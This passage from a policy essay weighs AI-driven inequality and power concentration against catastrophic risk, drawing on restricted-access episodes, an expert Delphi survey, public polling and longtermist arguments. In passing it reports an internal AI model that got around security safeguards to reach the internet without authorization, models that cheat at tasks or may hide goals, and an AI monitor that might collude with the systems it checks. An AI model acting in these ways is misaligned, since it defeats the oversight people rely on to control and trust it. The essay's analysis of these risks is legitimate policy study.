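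AI companies also face pressure from the people they want to hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, but his account is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. This pressure would disappear if AI systems did the research, so full automation could remove an incentive for safety as well as people's wages.

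Distrust of AI might also make regulation easier. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard University, writes that fear or dislike of AI unites American voters of both parties. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports growing calls for restrictions in Washington. But public anger may not produce good rules. Barak worries that countries will swing between extremes, perhaps blocking AI in healthcare while rushing to deploy autonomous weapons.

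Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many problems. In one version, job losses turn the public against AI, so companies build fewer data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their most profitable clients, which widens inequality. Terrorists then use AI in an attack. The American government panics and restricts new models to national security and the laboratories' own research. China starts a secret programme in response, and eventually one side strikes while it believes it is ahead.

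In this story, economic pain helps cause the panic, the panic makes access more unequal, and secrecy makes war more likely. Barak calls it a rough outline. Each step is believable, but there are many steps, and any of them might not happen.

### Leaders and followers

Rivalry between countries could turn inequality into a catastrophe more directly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that an AI arms race would encourage states to neglect safety and divert money from addressing other dangers. Barak adds that nuclear powers might be tempted to use their weapons before AI-built defences made them useless. A country falling behind in AI would have the most reason to fear losing its deterrent.

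A more equal race is not necessarily safer. A country can stop to test its systems without losing its place if it has a long lead, but not if its rival is a month behind. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

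In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Export controls preserve an inequality between countries to gain time, but they could also increase the other side's fear of falling behind, so their overall effect on the chance of war is unclear.

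### What caution could cost

Four common proposals for preventing a catastrophe would also affect who benefits from AI:

| Policy | Possible safety benefit | Possible effect on inequality | Evidence on inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to the most capable models | Fewer people can misuse them | Approved organizations get ahead of everyone else | Real cases show who gets access, but not the economic effect |
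| License developers | Careless companies can't build dangerous models | Fixed costs favour large companies | Argument |
| Create a single national or international project | Companies stop racing one another | One organization controls the best AI | Argument |
| Pause development | Safety research can catch up | Both benefits and job losses come later | Argument |

If a licence cost $10 million a year in tests, audits and legal advice, a firm with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. Requiring licences only for the most capable models would spare most small firms, but not one trying to compete with the leaders. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led people to accuse it of regulatory capture, or bending rules to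 its own advantage.

Merging AI companies into a single project would be the most centralized option. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for centralized control similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and strict rules for developers. Inspectors could monitor the companies and enforce these rules without a merger. A merger would end commercial racing, but customers and governments could no longer turn to a competitor, and a small group would find it easier to seize power. An international project could divide control among its members, but countries outside it would have no share of that control.

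The harm from a pause depends on how much good AI would otherwise do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people would die for each year of delay. But a pause would let workers keep their wages for longer and give governments more time to spread ownership before machines did most of the work.

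A badly designed pause could make inequality worse. Barak warns that such a pause might entrench the leading companies, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested weapons. If companies had to stop developing new models but could keep selling existing ones, they might also compete even harder for customers.

### The Mythos models

Anthropic's Mythos models are an example of restricted access. From April 2026, about 150 organizations had an early version, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but kept Mythos 5 restricted because of cybersecurity concerns.

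The American government then suspended access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds. Two weeks later it let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again. An anonymous source in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026) said many of them were Fortune 500 companies. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Fable 5 was still restricted, so for a time some of America's largest companies had Anthropic's more powerful model while the public was still waiting for Fable.

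The gap had narrowed by November 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 generally and Mythos 5.2 to approved organizations. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists the same price for both. It reports that Anthropic describes them as one underlying model, with extra safeguards in Fable against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Security and life-science organizations can apply for Mythos, and some large customers can use it through Anthropic's security product. A company that does ordinary software or office work can't get Mythos, but loses little because Fable is the same underlying model. The restriction may be hardest on people such as unpaid programmers who look for flaws in free software and have no institution to apply through.

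On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable models of their time. WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the pause would last until the company had better internal systems for flagging harmful use. Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. Amodei wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) noted that existing models stayed available.

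Anthropic could have new models long before the public does. Lotz reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on better ones. If general release came six months after training, Anthropic's researchers could use the model for more than five months before the public could. Delaying release makes misuse by outsiders less likely, but it can widen the gap between the company and everyone else.

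Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports his examples from October, which included holding Mythos back for four months and turning away firms controlled by China. Investors did not seem to find the November announcement costly. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), although one morning's trading is weak evidence about long-term costs.

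The most prominent critics complained that Anthropic was doing too little, not that it was shutting people out. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Mowshowitz calls the safety standard that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate".

### Publishing the weights

The opposite policy is to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and modify the model. Many companies can sell access to it, which pushes prices down. No company or official decides who counts as trusted. A hospital in Nigeria could use the model without sending patients' records abroad. People without powerful computers would still need a provider, but could choose among several.

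Developers who release open weights also give up the controls that Anthropic used for Mythos. Users can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do with it or take it back. Uuk and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act includes the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence a general-purpose model's risk.

Suppose one person in ten million wants to build a biological weapon. A billion users would include about 100 such people. If a company ran the model and caught 99 percent of them, it would miss one. If all 100 could download the model instead, nobody would be monitoring their use. They would still need materials and equipment, but Barak thinks many potential attackers may be able to get these, so he also wants other barriers, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

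In cybersecurity, wider access to AI could make people safer. Barak expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, because it makes fixing software cheap and lets small organizations afford constant monitoring. But attackers may adopt it sooner, and he is less sure which side it favours in biology.

Open models also limit how long restrictions can work. If they stay six to nine months behind the best models, as Imas suggested they might, restricting a dangerous ability gives defenders about that long to prepare and gives approved organizations an advantage for about the same time. If open models were several years behind, restrictions would give more protection, but the advantage would also last much longer.

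### Narrow restrictions or a broad pause

Barak wants restrictions that address specific, measurable risks rather than broad ones based on hypothetical dangers. For example, a company might stop its model from answering questions about biological weapons, but should not reserve the model for governments and a few trusted firms. He thinks monitoring can deter people who would not be put off by refusals. A North Korean intelligence officer might try an American model if the worst that could happen was a refusal, but not if the attempt could expose the whole plan.

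Barak also argues that national security and AI research are the riskiest uses of a model. If a model is reliable enough for those, its developer should be able to make it safe enough for the public. Keeping it internal might even be more dangerous, because failures can go unnoticed, whereas millions of public users would help find them.

The best reply accepts this comparison but concludes that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous for its developer to use. Lifland was answering Amodei rather than Barak, but his proposed pause would cover companies' internal research as well as new products. He does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, a government that waited for a measurable danger might act too late. A broad pause would also keep a few insiders from moving further ahead, provided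 governments could enforce it on everyone.

Barak wants a verified pause to be among the options, but he thinks it would be difficult to enforce, because companies might disguise training as ordinary use of a model, and very intrusive inspections could themselves concentrate power. He prefers narrower rules mainly because he fears that broad ones would concentrate power by reserving advanced AI for a few people. Narrow rules would be riskier if AI could become uncontrollable without warning, but he expects to see signs first. Current models may cheat at a task or misunderstand it, but he sees little sign that they secretly pursue unrelated goals. If that remained true, governments could tighten narrow rules in time, but they might not be able to if models learned to hide their goals before anyone noticed.

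### Measures that could help with both

Governments can share money more safely than dangerous abilities. They could tax AI profits and pay everyone a dividend while a model like Mythos stayed restricted. This would make incomes more equal without giving anyone a new way to build weapons. Barak expects that spreading the economic benefits would also make a "hot mess" less likely. However, a dividend would not give people more control over AI.

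Better safeguards could reduce the conflict between safety and access. Anthropic has tied the end of its release pause to better detection of harmful use, so progress on detection should make new models safer and bring them to the public sooner. Cheap AI security would help hospitals and city halls that can't afford full-time security staff and close weaknesses that attackers could use to start a wider crisis.

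Outside scrutiny of how laboratories use their own models may be the most promising measure. A model can be dangerous before its release. According to Lotz, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. A company's leaders could also misuse a model that few outsiders knew about. Inspectors with the same access as employees could look for both problems, and the company would not have to exclude customers or publish weights.

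Companies' own reports are not a substitute for outside evaluation. Amodei has admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, and Amodei wants legislation to include them. These evaluators would offer much weaker protection if the company could dismiss them or stop them from publishing their findings.

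Barak would also give legislators, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens strong AI models to help them watch the government. An AI monitor can read far more documents than a person can. Agencies might also let it examine secrets they would not show to a human inspector, because its operators can erase its memory afterwards. But a monitor that colluded with the systems it was checking would be worse than no monitor, so this oversight also depends on progress in alignment.

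## How do experts and the public rank the two concerns?

In late 2025, a large panel of AI experts rated concentrated power almost as severe a risk as dangerous AI capabilities. The public worries more about job losses and bias than about extinction. Neither result settles which concern deserves more research. The experts used a scale on which a large financial loss could count the same as the end of humanity, and surveys of the public measure worry, which people can feel about many problems without choosing between them.

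### A panel of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Nearly half worked at universities, and nine worked at frontier AI companies.

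Two of the 24 categories are mainly about who gains and who loses. "Power centralization" means that the owners of powerful AI accumulate power and resources and receive most of the benefits. "Inequality and unemployment" covers lost jobs, worse jobs and exploitative dependence on employers.

Several other categories describe ways AI could cause a catastrophe. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could cause mass harm by, for example, deceiving people, designing weapons or spreading copies of itself. The harm could come from misuse or from the system itself going wrong. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people's deliberate use of AI, and "misalignment" covers AI that acts against human goals.

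MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, asked how likely each of five levels of harm was between 2025 and 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Experts divided 100 points among the levels, so giving 20 points to the top level meant a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organizations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The average chances of catastrophic harm were:

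| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | About 10 |
| Inequality and unemployment | Between 11% and about 19% | 11% | At most about 8 |

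The trade publication PPC Land reported the 17 percent for environmental harm. The range for inequality and unemployment follows from the other results. Mitigations brought the risk down to 11 percent, and the largest falls for any risk were between 8 and 10 percentage points, so its starting figure can't have been much above 19 percent.

Under business as usual, dangerous capabilities are 3.5 points ahead of power centralization. With mitigations, the gap shrinks to about one point, and inequality and unemployment match power centralization. These gaps are too small to support a firm ranking. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the average, is 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities and 12.1 to 24.8 percent for power centralization. On average severity across all five levels, where 5 is the worst, dangerous capabilities scored 3.49 and power centralization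 scored 3.47.

Experts seem to expect ordinary measures to reduce the risks from dangerous capabilities and power centralization by similar proportions, 44 percent and 39 percent. The absolute reduction is slightly larger for dangerous capabilities, but that risk also started higher. The risk from inequality and unemployment fell by at most 42 percent of its starting level. If it started at 13 percent, it fell by only 15 percent of that level, which would mean experts consider it much harder to reduce than the other two.

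Some panel members explained why they expected distributional harms to persist. One called power centralization perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Another pointed out that inequality is already entrenched and that AI could take jobs while enriching its owners. Safeguards built into a model do little about either problem. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the findings, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that such risks may also call for competition policy and labour protections.

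Competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which companies or countries release unsafe systems, fell by the largest proportion, from 16.6 to 7 percent. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, described competition to Burnham as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A race could produce both a dangerous model and a monopoly. The rows of the table therefore overlap, and comparing the total chances for the "catastrophe" and "inequality" rows would count some events twice.

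### What the experts worry about most

Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. Saeri and colleagues also showed every expert the full list and asked them to choose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. If the choices had been spread evenly, at most 12.5 percent of experts would have chosen each risk.

| Risk | Share naming it a top concern |
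|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Power centralization came second, only four or five people ahead of dangerous capabilities. The inequality and unemployment category did not make the top five, so at most 21.6 percent of experts named it. The panel was evidently more worried about a few people gaining control than about lost jobs and wider pay gaps, at least over five years.

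These shares depend on how the list separates the concerns. An expert who feared that AI would enrich its owners at everyone else's expense could choose the item on power centralization, the one on inequality and unemployment, or both. Adding the two shares would count some people twice, while using either alone would understate how common the concern is. The same problem arises with an expert who feared a takeover by AI and had to choose between misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

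### Why these figures can't rank inequality against extinction

On the study's scale, harm is catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or something comparable such as "authoritarian lock-in". This top level has no upper limit, so it includes human extinction along with events thousands of times smaller.

Suppose one risk has a 20 percent chance of killing a million people, and another has a 19 percent chance of killing a million and a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion. Both would score 20 percent in the study, although the first would kill 200,000 people on average and the second about 80 million. The scores therefore leave out the difference that matters most to someone comparing inequality with extinction.

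The financial threshold for a catastrophe is lower still, at $100 billion, or about a third of one percent of what the United States produces in a year. One panel member, quoted by PPC Land, called the question "severely flawed" because AI had already done substantial harm by the study's definition. If 200 graphic designers who earned $50,000 each lost a year's work, they would lose $10 million, well above the $1 million threshold for "substantial" financial harm. If two million people at that salary lost a year's work, the loss would count as a catastrophe. The investment firm Apollo estimates that AI costs American workers at least $28 billion a year, which would add up to more than $100 billion in under four years.

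Some experts may not count such losses. If a company stops paying a designer and its shareholders keep the money, the designer is poorer but the country may not be. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including financial loss, discrimination, privacy and damage to democracy, but none of them is the distribution of income or wealth, so an expert rating inequality had to rate it in terms of other harms. One might have counted all the lost wages and quickly reached $100 billion, while another might have subtracted the owners' gains and given a much lower score.

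Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of harm at the same level may not be equally bad. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in may belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. They also warn that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the top level than a gradual social change doing so, which would lower the scores for inequality. The low financial threshold could raise them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

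Estimates are much lower when catastrophe is defined more strictly. Forecasting tournaments that asked about the chance of some 800 million people dying by 2030 produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. The panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities, 21.5 percent, is about 60 times the highest of these. The definition does not account for the whole difference, because the tournaments also surveyed different people, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

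The group of experts also differed from risk to risk. Of the panel members, 120 said they knew about dangerous capabilities, 80 about power centralization and 66 about inequality and unemployment. People often choose a field because its problems worry them. If AI security specialists are generally more pessimistic than labour economists, dangerous capabilities will score higher than inequality even if the two are equally serious.

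Averages can also hide disagreement. If half the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and the other half gave 41 percent, the average would be 21.5 percent, which none of them estimated. The real answers may not have been that polarized, but Saeri and colleagues report that experts diverged sharply over catastrophic outcomes. They were especially divided about dangerous capabilities, misalignment and power centralization, where there is no historical record of how often such things happen.

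Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of pragmatic mitigations short because they feared that specifying a budget would influence the answers. One expert may therefore have imagined a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, and another a large public programme to retrain workers. The difference between 11 percent for inequality and 12 percent for dangerous capabilities could reflect only how ambitious the imagined policies were. The researchers also did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and a funder would need to know both to decide where to spend additional money.

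The study's five-year horizon leaves out much of what makes each concern serious. Hereditary ranks take at least a generation to form, so we can learn almost nothing about stratification from the 11 percent for inequality and unemployment. The study would also exclude an AI takeover in 2035.

Vasco Grilo raised a further problem in a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), which announced the results. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes rather than just AI. Cybercrime, recessions and coups happened before anyone used AI. As AI becomes part of nearly everything, it will play some role in most disasters, including many that would have happened without it. To measure how much risk AI adds, the study would have needed a second set of estimates for a world with less AI.

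The study is still useful evidence about what specialists believe, and its panel of AI risk experts did not treat inequality as a side issue. But the people who answer surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 completed the survey. Of the panel, 79 percent came from Europe or North America. "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen," Slattery told Burnham, describing them as things that experts think deserve attention now.

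### What the public worries about

Poll results on the public's concern about extinction from AI vary widely. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 70 percent agreed. When students at Harvard asked 273 undergraduates about the same statement in 2024, about 40 percent agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports both figures but cautions against comparing them directly because the populations and dates differ.

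*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review that draws mostly on older surveys, found that people's main concerns were losing jobs, privacy and control. In one international survey, 53 percent of respondents expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. In an American survey, only 12 percent feared a catastrophic outcome.

These results are compatible. Someone can want governments to guard against extinction without expecting it, and a voter who agrees that extinction should be a global priority may think the same about unemployment. To learn how people rank the two concerns, a pollster would have to make them choose, for example by having them divide a fixed budget between preventing an AI disaster and sharing the gains from AI. Questions about job losses would also be a poor substitute for questions about inequality, because a person can fear for their own job without caring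 how wealth is distributed.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

After the extinction statement appeared in 2023, several critics argued that it would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing. Deborah Raji said that a science-fiction story was distracting people from problems they could start to solve immediately. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, argued that putting hypothetical harms ahead of existing ones shifts resources and legislators' attention.

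Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk changes what people worry about. They ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. They then measured participants' concern about both catastrophic and immediate risks. They had registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose a convenient comparison after seeing the results.

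Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were still much more concerned about present problems, including biased decisions and lost jobs, than about catastrophe, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Gilardi concluded that public debate should not be "either-or".

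The number of participants makes a large distraction effect unlikely. If Hoes and Gilardi divided them evenly among three experiments with three groups each, every group had about 1,200 people. Comparing two groups of that size would usually detect a shift of just over a tenth of a standard deviation, which would move a person with average concern down to about the 45th percentile. A smaller effect could have gone undetected.

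However, reading a few headlines is different from living through years of news coverage. A person who sees one story about extinction can easily keep worrying about their job, but a newspaper that runs such stories every week may have less room for stories about wages. The finding also doesn't show whether talk about present harms makes people take catastrophe less seriously. The present harms in the study were mainly bias, misinformation and job losses, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about concern over inequality.

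### Does it divert money and political attention?

Worrying about extinction need not make people worry less about present harms, but a legislature has limited time to spend on either. If a committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends four of them on extinction, only six remain for everything else. Researchers and grants are also limited. Work on extinction could therefore take resources from work on present harms even if every voter cared about both, and the experiments do not test this possibility.

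Events in 2023 provide some evidence that interest in extinction did not crowd out other concerns in American policy. That interest rose sharply in the spring, yet President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as severe risks. Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, privacy, deepfakes and election interference.

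Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organizers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. This is reasonable, since environmental summits also tend to focus on climate change rather than litter. But inequality between countries is an international problem too, so it did not have to be left to national governments.

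Grants to organizations that work on present harms did not fall that year. These are some of the grants from the Ford Foundation, a major American funder of such work:

| Recipient | 2021 grant | August 2023 grant | Change in yearly amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over five years | $1.33 million over three years | From about $0.11 million to $0.44 million |
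| Distributed AI Research Institute | $1.00 million over three years | $1.10 million over two years | From about $0.33 million to $0.55 million |

On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to address present harms from AI. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the surge of interest in extinction risk.

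Google searches show a similar pattern. Interest in leading critics of present AI harms and in their organizations was mostly at least as high after the surge as before. A simple statistical model covers searches from January 2022 onwards and adjusts for general interest in AI. In this model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction is linked to a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most of the other estimates are too close to zero to interpret. Another news event could have affected several kinds of search at once, so the model is weak evidence about cause and effect.

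Arvind Narayanan, one of the three critics who replied to the extinction statement in 2023, has since said he was wrong about concern over extinction distracting from AI's present harms. He doubts that it has done harm through its effect on either individual opinions or the groups that try to influence policy. He thinks campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

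An increase in funding for work on present harms doesn't rule out that concern about extinction diverted money from it, because most of the new money could still have gone to preventing extinction. Suppose annual funding for present harms rises from $10 million to $15 million, while funding to prevent catastrophe rises from $10 million to $60 million. The share for present harms falls from 50 to 20 percent, even though the amount grows. Whether the extra $50 million was diverted depends on what its donors would otherwise have funded, which the totals don't show. It was diverted if they would have funded research on bias or wages, but not if they would have given it to art museums.

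The grants in the table also went to groups concerned mainly with bias and accountability, so they are poor evidence about funding for research on who will own the machines. That research could be short of money even while work on biased algorithms is well funded. Staff are even harder to track than money, because when an economist studies AI takeovers instead of the taxation of capital, there is no record of the tax research they would otherwise have done.

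Even proof of diversion would not show that anyone had made a mistake. If the chance of extinction from AI is negligible, money spent on preventing it is wasted, whether or not it would otherwise have gone to research on inequality. If the chance is 5 percent, moving some money from inequality to extinction could be justified. Critics and supporters of the 2023 statement disagree mainly about the size of the risk, which data on grants and headlines can't settle.

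## How can inequality be weighed against the chance of catastrophe?

People who agree on how likely extinction and extreme inequality are can still disagree about which matters more. The usual way to compare them is by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A programme with a 1 percent chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of 10,000 lives, the same as one that is certain to save 10,000.

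### The case for putting extinction first

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), argues that reducing existential risk should dominate whenever we act out of concern for humanity as a whole. Suppose Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for 100 years. That makes 10 million billion future lives. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives in expectation. On this arithmetic, cutting the chance of extinction by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point would count for more than a policy worth an extra life to each of the eight billion people now alive.

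The argument is longtermist, meaning it gives great weight to the far future. It assumes that good lives add value no matter how far in the future they are lived, and whether or not those people would have existed anyway. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Maxipok does not rule out work on inequality. Bostrom's categories of existential catastrophe include "flawed realisation", in which humanity develops advanced technology but in a terrible and irreversible way. A hereditary hierarchy could qualify if it were bad enough. But someone who followed the rule strictly would ignore inequality that lasted a few centuries, or that lasted forever but made the future only somewhat worse, unless it made a catastrophe more likely.

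### Does a dangerous world make prevention more valuable?

Toby Ord, who shares Bostrom's view of the stakes, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high risk usually weakens rather than strengthens the case for prevention, because a species in constant danger has a short future to protect.

Suppose every century of human life is equally valuable and carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of everything from now on is five centuries, including this one. Halving this century's risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of getting those five centuries, which is worth half a century. Now suppose the risk is only 2 percent per century. The future is worth 50 centuries if humanity survives this one, but halving the risk adds only 1 point,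 so the gain is again half a century. In general, if r is the risk per century, v is the value of a century and f is the fraction of this century's risk that someone removes, the gain is:

(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only the value of one century, which is large but not astronomical.

Preventing catastrophe becomes far more valuable if humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent adds 16 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut adds only 0.4 of a century, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety.

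Thorstad doubts that safety will come so soon. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds no detailed account of how wisdom would reduce the risk enough. Another reason for optimism comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which people value extra consumption less as they get richer and spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, equipment that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Countries also have little incentive to pay for safety when most of the benefit goes to others.

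He sets aside the important possibility that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilization under a single authority that can manage every threat. That would make preventing extinction this century very valuable, but people's safety would depend on an extreme concentration of power.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's calculation. Bostrom multiplies a tiny reduction in risk by a billion years of future lives, but preventing extinction in this century doesn't prevent it in later ones. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Ord's estimate for this century is about 90,000 times higher.

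The correction can change practical decisions. Thorstad reworks a cost estimate for a 250-billion-dollar biosecurity programme that lowers the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent. The original estimate, in its most favourable case, was about 13 cents per year of life saved. Allowing for a total extinction risk of 20 percent per century raises the cost to 50 dollars, or to 250 dollars if the programme reduces the biological risk only in this century. Thorstad's benchmark for good global health programmes is about 100 dollars. Preventing extinction could still be worth paying for, but its advocates would have to compare it with other good causes instead of assuming that it is always the better choice.

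### Making a surviving future better

The longtermist argument can also support work on inequality. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to make survival more likely, meaning the avoidance of catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. The other is to improve the future if people survive, which he calls flourishing.

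The expected value of the future is roughly the chance of survival multiplied by the value of a surviving future, measured as a share of the best that people could feasibly achieve. MacAskill's illustrative figures are an 80 percent chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10 percent of the best, which give an expected value of 8 percent. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 percent of the best would add as much value as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

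The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the essay, gives a range of plausible figures. If the chance of survival is 65 percent and surviving futures are half as good as possible, flourishing is 1.9 times as large a problem as survival. If the chance of survival is 99 percent and surviving futures are 1 percent as good as possible, it is 9,801 times as large.

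The supplement also argues that a world that narrowly escapes catastrophe is probably badly run. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. The well-run world has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 percent of the best possible one. The badly run world has a 38 percent risk and a future worth 1 percent of the best. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 percent chance that they are in the badly run world. The future they save is therefore worth about 1.9 percent of the best on average, compared with 10 percent if both worlds were still equally likely.

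Inequality is only one of the ways a future could fall short, so MacAskill's figures don't make it 36 times as important as extinction. Even people who share everything equally could mistreat conscious machines, waste the resources of space or have mistaken values. On his figures, inequality would have to account for about a thirty-sixth of the shortfall to match the risk of catastrophe. That isn't implausible, since the people who own and control the most would have the most influence over how humanity uses its resources, but nobody has measured inequality's share.

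Maxipok would still be a good rule if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a case where they are not. In this case, there is a 1 percent chance that terrorists will soon kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make all future civilization 5 percent less valuable. Anyone following maxipok would choose the government, even though the expected value would be 95 percent of what it could be with the government and 99 percent without it.

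One defence of maxipok is that any decent civilization would eventually discover what is valuable and pursue it. But a permanent dictator might never learn what is good, or might not care. Another defence is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. If billions of happy, free people on a flourishing Earth are already close to that limit, most of what is at stake is whether humanity survives. This view is hard to dismiss, because few people would accept a 99.9 percent chance of extinction for a small chance of something better than such a world. Someone who holds this view should find MacAskill's figure of 10 percent far too low.

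### A worked example

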